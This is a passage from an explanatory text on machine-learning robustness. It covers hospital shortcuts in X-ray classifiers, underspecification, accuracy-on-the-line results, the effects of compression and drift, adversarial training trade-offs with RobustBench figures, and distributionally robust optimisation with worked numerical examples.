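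To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
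| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network's score rose on images from familiar hospitals and fell on images from Indiana. In the most unequal set, the hospital's name alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76, higher than the network trained on balanced data achieved.

Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise. The network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai also did better on the Indiana images than networks trained on images from the NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone, though the margins of error overlap. A buyer in Indiana would probably have been right to pick the network with the best score, even though its score was lower in Indiana.

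Removing obvious clues such as metal markers wouldn't have been enough. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The markers helped, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and its settings, can also act as shortcuts, and cropping can't remove them.

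A test at another hospital can also miss shortcuts, so a system can pass it and still fail at the next hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on X-rays from two sources, one for patients with COVID-19 and the other for patients without it, as the developers of several published systems had done. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts, because clues such as the patient's sex and position carried over to the new images.

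### Fifty networks with the same score

In the marker example, the best classifier for the training data has to use the shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which a training process could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Such a process is called underspecified. One of these models may also work well elsewhere, but nothing in the training process favours it.

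Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let β be the number of people that one infected person infects per day at the start, and *D* the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early cases grow at a rate of

$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}.$$

The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so the early case counts fit both pairs equally well. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second. A forecaster needs other information to choose between them, such as how long patients stay infectious.

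The same thing happens in networks with millions of weights, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

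Using a larger network and first training it on a much bigger collection of images helped, but didn't remove the problem. This network averaged 86.2% on ordinary images and 55.5% on pixelated ones. Its copies varied by only 0.8 points on pixelated images, but by 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. Copies of an eye-disease model showed similar differences on images from a type of camera not used in training. Copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, were trained to judge how similar two sentences were. Their test scores were nearly equal, but the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

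Because of underspecification, greater robustness doesn't always require lower standard accuracy. If 50 models are equally accurate on ordinary images, a developer can choose the one that is most accurate on pixelated ones. The developer still has to pay for the extra training runs and decide which disturbances to test. In the ImageNet experiment, a model's accuracy on one kind of damage was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on another, so choosing the best model for pixelated images might not help with blurred ones.

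### Accuracy on the line

This evidence suggests that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere, but the 50 copies had almost the same ordinary accuracy, and developers usually compare models that differ by much more. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern networks, and tested each on familiar and shifted data. The shifts included new photographs of the same kinds of object, simulated fog, wildlife cameras in new places, and satellite images from later years.

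In most cases, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on shifted data, and the relationship was remarkably regular. After a rescaling of both accuracies, the models fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})+b.$$

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. For several variants of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line accounted for over 99% of the variation between models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of familiar training data moved it along the line but not off it.

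Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory, in which each class of data forms a bell-shaped cloud and *b* is roughly zero. The slope *a* is then the factor by which the shift shrinks the distance between the classes, divided by the factor by which it increases the noise. If the distance shrinks to 70% and the noise stays the same, then *a* = 0.7, with these results:

| Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ÷ familiar | Errors multiply by |
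|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 0.96 | 5.2 |

The best choice among these three models is the one with the highest accuracy in both conditions. It is also the most robust if we divide one accuracy by the other, as Rabanser and colleagues do. But a hospital that had planned for one error in 100 would get more than five, the largest proportional increase of the three models.

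Because accuracy alone predicts so much, researchers needed a way to tell whether a method adds anything else. *Effective robustness*, which Miller and colleagues credit to earlier work by Taori's group, is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what the line predicts:

$$E(f)=\text{shifted accuracy of } f-L(\text{familiar accuracy of } f),$$

where *L* gives the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model on the line. In the table's setting, a model with 95% familiar accuracy and 90% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of 2.5 points. A model with 80% and 75% has 2.8 points, but it is worse in both conditions, so effective robustness is a good way to judge a training method and a bad way to choose a product.

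Few of the models that Miller and colleagues tested had much effective robustness. One exception was a group of networks trained on ImageNet and used on CIFAR-10 without further training. These networks lost less accuracy on the shifted data than the line predicted. Fine-tuning (further training on data for a specific task) usually brought models back to the line. Miller and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during fine-tuning. These results fit the argument for balancing performance with robustness, because a model can start with some robustness and lose it as developers optimise it for one set of data.

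Newer evidence from driving shows the same mix of results. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained five models to predict where road users will go. They withheld from training the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, then tested the models on those scenes with the irrelevant road users removed. The removal should hardly have affected the predictions, but the average error rose by 19.6%, compared with 0.4% when they withheld scenes at random. The models' ranking by this error stayed the same, as Miller and colleagues would expect. The crudest model used no information about the map or other road users. Its error rose by only 11% but was still more than twice that of any other model.

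### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found is also medical. In Camelyon17, models examine tissue images to detect breast cancer that has spread. The shifted images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The line also fit poorly for some kinds of artificial noise.

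The theory suggests a reason, because it assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. Random changes to thousands of pixels mostly satisfy this assumption, but a change of hospital may alter the feature that a model was using as a shortcut.

Wrong labels can reverse the usual pattern, in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits in which the colour was a shortcut and some of the labels were wrong. Among models trained until they fitted every wrong label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. Stopping training earlier restored the usual pattern. Real data sets contain many wrong labels, so training for the last fraction of a per cent of accuracy can make a model less accurate when conditions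 change.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise the more general objection that averaging can produce the line itself. Suppose a shortcut points to the wrong answer in 20% of the shifted images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar accuracy | 85% | 95% |
| Shifted, shortcut harmless (80% of images) | 80% | 93% |
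| Shifted, shortcut misleading (20%) | 60% | 40% |
| Shifted, all images | 76% | 82.4% |

Model B has higher average accuracy in both conditions, but it relies more on the shortcut and does much worse on the images where the shortcut misleads. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote a program that searches shifted test sets for groups of images like these, and found them in widely used benchmarks. Such a search will always find some images that good models fail on by chance. The result is stronger evidence because the images in each group also shared recognisable features, which random failures wouldn't.

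If a buyer knows only two models' average scores, the model with the higher score is usually the better choice under changed conditions as well. But the buyer can't tell from the average whether the model is safe for a particular group of patients, and the exceptions to this pattern include the medical cases where errors do the most harm.

### What larger models have changed

Pathology is a good field for testing whether a richer objective and broader data make large models robust, because several groups have trained foundation models (large networks meant for reuse in many tasks) on huge numbers of tissue images. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve of these models with older networks under eleven realistic disturbances. The foundation models were consistently more robust and transferred better to dissimilar data. But the gains shrank as the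 models got larger, and some mid-sized models did as well as larger ones or better.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models and found that their internal representations predicted the hospital an image came from more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on these representations made a mistake, it tended to confuse an image with images of other classes from the same hospital.

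To measure this, researchers take an image, find others that the model represents as similar, and check whether those share its biology or its hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a comparison by Kömen and colleagues of 20 models, which scored between 0.463 and 0.877. None was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). That partly supports the performance-first view, though developers with more data may also differ in other ways. Correcting both the images and the representations for differences between hospitals didn't remove the loss of accuracy.

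More data of the same kind may not make a model robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out a flaw in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with tissue from more than 140 institutions. Each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the site can infer the diagnosis. Here too, some robustness could be gained without losing performance, but it had to be made part of the training. In the paper, fine-tuning against differences in stain and scanner improved both robustness and performance on later tasks.

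### Which features keep working

A theory of what causes an outcome may help a designer predict which features will stay useful when conditions change. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on conflicts between the aims of trustworthy AI, that features that cause the outcome stay predictive when the surroundings change, while shortcuts don't. Faulty wiring causes house fires in every city, but a postcode that predicts fires in one city doesn't help predict them in another.

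X-rays need a slightly different version, because shading in the lungs is an effect of pneumonia and not a cause. What stays the same is the way the disease produces the shading. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) states the condition formally. If *y* is the label, a core feature *x*ᶜ satisfies

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c\mid y)=P_{\text{use}}(x^c\mid y),$$

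and a spurious feature does not. Shading should appear in about the same share of pneumonia patients at any hospital, whereas a metal marker won't.

Even a core feature can mislead if the disease becomes rarer. Suppose shading appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, at every hospital. At a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia, as in Mount Sinai's data, 82% of patients with shading have the disease. At a hospital where 1% have pneumonia, 8% of patients with shading have it. Even a network that had learned only real signs of disease would therefore need a new threshold where the disease is rarer.

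In practice, it is hard to tell which features are causal. Binkyte and colleagues accept that observational data alone can't generally settle this, so researchers also need outside knowledge or data from varied conditions. Methods that try to learn stable features automatically have had limited success. On clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that these methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was so strong that ordinary training relied on it completely. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

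Binkyte and colleagues also cite a result that is more encouraging for the performance-first view. Richens and Everitt showed theoretically that an agent that performs well across enough different environments must have learned a causal model of the world. But this requires good performance in all of those environments, so a high average in one isn't enough.

### What cheaper models lose

Developers also optimise for speed and cost, often by compressing a finished model. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one.

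All three can remove margins, as an engineer does by switching off idle servers. Suppose a quantised model can store only 15 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, which are 0.143 apart. A weight of 0.05 then rounds to 0. If that weight matters only for an unusual dialect, the average score hardly changes. If accuracy fell from 90% to 60% for 1% of users, overall accuracy would drop by 0.3 percentage points, which most buyers would accept for a model that costs half as much to run.

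In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) found that compressed versions of language models such as BERT did about as well as the originals on familiar data but significantly worse on shifted data. The compressed models relied too heavily on examples that a shortcut could solve and did badly on the harder ones.

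*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio et al., 2024) found that quantisation did the most damage in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, and that mathematical reasoning also suffered quickly. In Japanese, automatic tests showed an average drop of 1.7%, while human judges who read answers to realistic prompts reported a drop of 16%. So the automatic tests missed most of a loss that Japanese users would have noticed.

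These models are now old, and the damage depends on the compression method and how far a developer takes it. Compression and robustness needn't conflict. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that taking larger steps during training can make networks both easier to compress and less dependent on shortcuts. Because the original model is still available, a developer can check for harm fairly easily by comparing it with the compressed model on each language or group of users.

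### Accuracy that wears out

A model can also fail without anyone changing or moving it, because the world around it changes. Data drift is a distribution shift that develops over time. It can happen when a hospital replaces its scanners, a disease becomes more common, or spammers stop using the words that a filter learned to catch.

Drift can turn a rare group into a common one. If the share of portable images in the opening example grew by one percentage point a month, overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 89% in a year. Each monthly drop would be under half a point, which is easy to mistake for noise. The hospital would notice the decline only if someone kept checking the system's answers against confirmed diagnoses.

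Models that are more accurate at first may also be more accurate later, when conditions have changed. Miller and colleagues trained models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. Models that did well on the older images also did well on the later ones. This is a reason to choose the more accurate model, though it still needs checking over time.

The usual remedy for drift is more training on recent data. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network trained this way can gradually lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. This differs from the better-known problem of forgetting old ones. The researchers trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, but accuracy on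 each new task fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a simple linear model.

As training went on, more and more of the network's units stopped responding to any input, its weights grew, and its internal representations became less varied. These changes may not show in the current score, because a network can do well on its current task while becoming less able to learn new ones, which makes it less resilient.

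Dohare and colleagues kept the network able to learn by regularly resetting a tiny share of its least-used units. A newly reset unit contributes nothing to the current task, so someone optimising only for current accuracy would have no reason to reset it. Retraining a network from scratch also restores its ability to learn, but can be very expensive for a large model. Losing that ability matters most for systems that have to keep learning while they work, such as robots, and less for systems that stay fixed after release, as most language models do. The experiments used far smaller networks than a typical product does and put them through far more changes of task.

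## What protection against the worst case costs in ordinary performance

When a network is trained only to reduce its average error, a change too small for a person to notice can often make it misclassify, with high confidence, an image it had classified correctly. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. Training the network against the most damaging of these changes makes such attacks much less successful, but it usually also makes the network less accurate on ordinary images.

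*Standard accuracy* is the share of correct answers on ordinary test data. *Robust accuracy* is the share of answers that stay correct under every allowed disturbance. Robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged counts as an allowed disturbance.

### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss from the first section through two nested optimisations. For each image, the inner optimisation finds the disturbance δ in an allowed set Δ that increases the loss most. The outer one adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. In image research, Δ usually allows each pixel to change by at most a small amount ε, commonly 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white.

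An imaginary classifier adds two features, each multiplied by a weight of 1, and diagnoses illness if the total is positive. One ill patient has features of 1.0 and 0.1, so the score is 1.1. A disturbance can change each feature by up to 0.2. A training step goes as follows.

1. Find the worst disturbance. It lowers both features by 0.2, to 0.8 and −0.1, and the score falls to 0.7.
2. Calculate the loss on the disturbed features. With the standard logistic loss, it is 0.40 instead of 0.29.
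3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss. With a step size of 1, they become 1.27 and 0.97.

Ordinary training on the same patient would have raised both weights, to 1.25 and 1.02. The adversarial step lowers the second weight because the second feature is so weak that the disturbance reverses its sign.

Nobody can calculate the worst disturbance for a deep network exactly. The training program works out which way to move each pixel to raise the loss, moves all the pixels slightly, and repeats this several times without exceeding ε. It has to search again at every update, so an update with ten search steps takes about eleven passes through the network and back instead of one.

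### Ninety-nine per cent accuracy, nineteen per cent robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy, in addition to requiring more computing time and data. It describes a simple artificial problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability *p*, say 95%. There are also many weak features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η times the label. Suppose there are 900 of them and η is 0.1. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its centre is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time.

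An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can move all the weak features towards the wrong label, shifting their centre from 0.1 to −0.1. The sign of their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that relies on it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

A cleverer combination of the features can't escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the allowed error rate, and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, then

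$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With *p* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19 × 0.01, or 19%.

Counting cases shows why. The strong feature is wrong in about 500 of 10,000 cases. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 100 of those 500 cases, or 20%. In the other 9,500 cases, the attacker reverses the weak features, so the strong feature points to one label and the weak features to the other, as in the 500 before the attack. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so it again follows the strong feature at most 20% of the time and gets at most 1,900 cases right. The 500 don't add to this total, because under attack all their features point to the wrong label. A classifier could get some of them right only by making many more errors on ordinary cases.

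| Standard accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

Each point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. More data wouldn't change this, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the true probabilities. With a better strong feature, one that was right 99% of the time, a classifier could reach 99% on both measures.

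Tsipras and colleagues found a related effect on real images. With few training images, adversarial training could raise standard accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the disturbed copies served as extra examples. As the training sets grew, the gain shrank and then became a loss. The robust networks also relied more on features that people would recognise, so some of the accuracy lost in robust training probably depended on patterns that people ignore.

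The theorem shows that the conflict can be unavoidable, but it uses data designed to produce that conflict. It does not establish whether photographs or X-rays resemble those data.

### Setting the balance with one parameter

A designer who accepts some conflict needs a way to choose a point between the extremes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, provided one with a training method called TRADES. It starts from an identity:

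$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed disturbance could push across its decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. If a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 images wrong and another 300 are right but vulnerable, its robust error is 38%.

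For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, TRADES minimises the average of

$$\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)+\max_{X'}\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big).$$

The function *f* gives an image *X* a score whose sign is the answer, *Y* is the correct label, and *X′* is any allowed disturbed version of the image. The penalty φ is high when its input is negative and falls as the input grows. The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises disagreement between the scores of the original and disturbed images.

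The second term doesn't contain the correct label, so a classifier that gave every image the same answer would satisfy it. This is the robust but useless system from the first section. A small λ gives agreement more weight and pushes training towards such a classifier, while a large λ pushes it towards standard accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a line divided into segments of length ε that alternate between two labels. Every point is within ε of a point with the other label, so a classifier that labels every point correctly has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

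On photographs, the method reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most about 47% for a group of earlier defences under the same kind of attack. An entry based on the method also won a 2018 competition on adversarial attacks that drew roughly 2,000 entries. But the designer still has to choose λ, and the right value depends on how often disturbances occur and how much harm the resulting errors do, which can't be determined from the training images.

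### Whether real images force a choice

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the conflict comes from current training methods, not from the images. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard collections, defining distance as the largest difference at any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Usual ε | Closest training images of different classes |
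|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. The gap is more than twice ε in every collection, and the same is true of the distances between test and training images.

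If this separation holds for all the images a classifier could be given, a perfect robust classifier exists. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, and the classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. After a disturbance smaller than *r*, an image is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from any other, so its label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, *r* would be 0.106, over three times the usual ε.

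This is a good reply to the claim that the artificial example proves image classifiers must lose accuracy. But building the classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class, and a developer has only a sample. A new picture of a cat may be far from every picture of a dog and even further from the cats in the training set.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) develops this objection. It describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a classifier with perfect standard accuracy is easy to learn, and argues that learning a robust one still takes more data. This could happen if, for example, one faint pixel always revealed the label. A program could learn that rule from a handful of examples, but a tiny disturbance would make the rule fail. A classifier that recognised the object's shape might withstand the disturbance,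 but shapes vary far more than one pixel, so learning them would take many more examples.

The experiments of Yang and colleagues partly fit this explanation. The three most robust training methods they tested, including TRADES, did much better on training images than on test images, a common sign that a model has too little data or fits it too closely. The researchers then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. For TRADES and one other method, dropout narrowed the gap and improved both standard and robust accuracy on test images. So some of the loss was avoidable, but a developer who knows that a better classifier exists in principle still doesn't know how much data it would take to find it.

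### How far the gap has narrowed

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks against the same set of automated attacks. If someone finds a stronger attack on one of them, the leaderboard uses the lower result. These were some of its entries for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, with ε at or very near 8/255.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
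| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Large network, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Same network design with extra data, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Larger network with 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two entries from 2020 come from the same paper and use the same network design. Extra data raised standard accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7, so the developers didn't have to give up one for the other. Later developers used generative models to produce more training images. The best entry was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

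A buyer can learn almost nothing about robustness here from standard accuracy. The two networks with standard accuracies near 94% have robust accuracies of 0% and 73.71%. Standard accuracy predicted robustness much better in the tests of natural shifts described earlier, where few models had much effective robustness. Networks seem to need specific training to withstand an attacker.

The best robust network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary one, but this understates the accuracy lost by making a network robust. The robust network is much larger and was trained on far more data, and an ordinary network with the same resources would probably do better than 94.78%. The best network's robust accuracy is also still 20 points below its standard accuracy, so an attacker could turn about a fifth of its correct answers into errors.

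CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes instead of ten, remains much harder. The most robust network on RobustBench has a standard accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. Another entry, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, has a standard accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80%. It gains almost eight points of standard accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. This requires running two networks, but it shows that the trade-off a single network reaches is not fixed.

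All these robust accuracies could still fall, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would work. One defence on the CIFAR-10 list scored 18.5% against the automatic attacks but 7.4% against a longer search. A few training methods produce networks whose robustness developers can prove mathematically. The leaderboard includes one such network that is provably correct on at least 32.24% of test images under every allowed disturbance, but its standard accuracy is 44.73%. That network is very small, so its figures don't measure how much provable robustness generally lowers standard accuracy.

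The choice of Δ also limits every result. Changing each pixel by 3% is convenient to study, but rotating a photograph can change many pixels by far more. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of disturbances depends on the application. Ranking first on this leaderboard does not show that a network would work with a new hospital scanner.

### Ignoring the rarest disturbances

Much of the cost of worst-case training comes from insisting on *every* disturbance in Δ. The middle position of Robey and colleagues, described in the first section, ignores a share ρ of them. Its condition for a classifier *h* on an image *x* with label *y* is

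$$\Pr_\delta\big[h(x+\delta)\ne y\big]\le\rho,$$

where δ is now a random disturbance. With ρ = 0.01, the answer has to be right under 99% of them.

The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows how much difference this can make. The attacker succeeded by moving 900 weak features in the wrong direction at once. If each feature instead moved by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, the changes would mostly cancel out. The average of the 900 would typically move by about 0.004, while its centre is 0.1 from zero. A classifier using this average would satisfy the condition at ρ = 0.01 in about 99.7% of cases. Its standard accuracy is 99.9%, so the conflict with robustness almost disappears. Its robust accuracy in the strict sense is still close to zero.

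Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives more general results of this kind. In the high-dimensional problems he analyses, the best probabilistically robust classifier can match the best possible standard accuracy, and learning it takes no more data than ordinary training. The original paper also reports a good balance between average and worst-case performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with considerably less computation than adversarial training.

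Whether designers can safely ignore rare disturbances depends on where the disturbances come from. Accidental ones, such as dust on a lens or noise in a sensor, are very unlikely to produce the one combination of 900 changes that causes an error. Ignoring rare disturbances is therefore often sensible when protecting against accidents, provided the designer's random disturbances resemble the real ones. But a determined attacker will search for the combination that causes an error, even if it is one in a billion, so a system designed this way remains vulnerable to attack.

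### Protecting against a different population

Adversarial training disturbs each image separately. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, protects against changes in the whole population of data. It chooses the decision *x* that minimises the worst average loss over every population *P* within a distance *r* of the training data:

$$\min_x\;\max_{P:\,d(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[f(x,z)\big].$$

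Here P̂ is the training data, *z* is a case from the population and *f* is the loss. The distance *d* is often the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one population into the other. Raising every patient's blood pressure by one unit gives a distance of 1, and so does raising a tenth of the patients' by ten units. A radius of 1 therefore covers both small changes to many cases and large changes to a few.

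If the radius is too small, the new population may lie outside the protected set. If it is too large, the designer pays to guard against populations that never appear. Earlier theoretical bounds captured only part of this. They generally got worse as the radius grew, which made robustness look like pure cost. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived a bound on the loss in a specific new population. Measured relative to the best possible decision for that population, it has the form

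$$\text{excess loss}\le L\,D(r)+\Lambda(r)+C.$$

*D(r)* is the distance from the new population to the nearest population inside the protected set, and it shrinks as the radius *r* grows. *L* limits how fast the loss can rise as the data change. Λ(*r*), the penalty for caution, is the most that the loss of the best decision for the original population could rise within the radius. It never falls as the radius grows. *C* covers sampling error and the difference between the best achievable losses in the two populations, and doesn't depend on *r*. Once the radius reaches the new population, *D(r)* is zero, so increasing the radius further cannot improve the bound.

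The corresponding bound for ordinary training has no penalty, but its first term uses the full distance between the populations. The robust bound isn't always lower. In an example from the paper, *L* is 1 and Λ(*r*) equals *r*. With a radius of 0.5 and a shift of 0.8, the first two terms of the robust bound add up to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, the same as for ordinary training. If the shift is only 0.2, they add up to 0.5, compared with 0.2 for ordinary training.

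In this example, a designer chooses *x* between 0 and 1 and then loses |1 − *xz*|, where *z* was always 1 in the training data. Ordinary training picks *x* = 1, and so does distributionally robust optimisation at any radius below 1. At a larger radius it switches to *x* = 0, where the loss is 1 whatever the value of *z*. In most real problems the decision would change more gradually, but a designer can't assume that a slightly larger radius gives slightly more protection.

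Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing. In robust satisficing, the designer sets a tolerable loss on the training data and looks for the decision whose loss rises most slowly as the population moves away from that data. In the same example, a tolerable loss of 0.6 gives *x* = 0.4.

| Value of *z* in use | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0 | 0.6 |
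| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| −2 | 3 | 1.8 |

The cautious decision is worse if nothing changes or *z* falls a little, but much better after a large shift. The analysis favours DRO if designers know the size of the shift but not its direction, because they can set the radius to that size. Robust satisficing can do better if they know the direction but badly underestimate the size.

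Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a stocking problem where demand rises. Both robust methods order more stock in advance to avoid expensive emergency orders later. Robust satisficing had the lower total cost when early orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. This advantage narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed when the planner had overestimated the rise. The theory compares upper bounds, which may be far above actual losses, but the simulation results match its main predictions.

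### When protection pays for itself

To judge whether the protection is worthwhile, a designer has to compare how much it reduces performance in ordinary conditions with how much loss it prevents in changed ones. A radius or λ alone doesn't settle this. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) provides figures for such a comparison from a small simulated game.

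Four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. Risky actions can bring higher rewards, but the more agents choose them, the more likely the group is to fall into a trap. If all four take the risk, the chance of falling into the trap is 60% under training conditions and 100% after a shift of 0.4. The chance is zero in both cases if all four choose the safe action.

The researchers trained the agents with different radii and then tested them without further learning. The last column below, which isn't from the paper, gives the probability of the large shift at which protected and unprotected agents would perform equally well on average.

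| Training radius | Return, no shift | Return, large shift | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no protection) | 0.366 | 0.037 | |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 | 8.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 | 11.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 | 11.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 0.257 | 12.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 | 11.9% |

To calculate it, let *c* be the return that protection gives up in normal conditions and *g* the return that it saves after a shift. If the shift has probability *q*, protection costs (1 − *q*)*c* and saves *qg* on average. If a loss after the shift also matters *k* times as much as a loss in normal conditions, the two are equal when

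$$q^*=\frac{c}{c+kg}.$$

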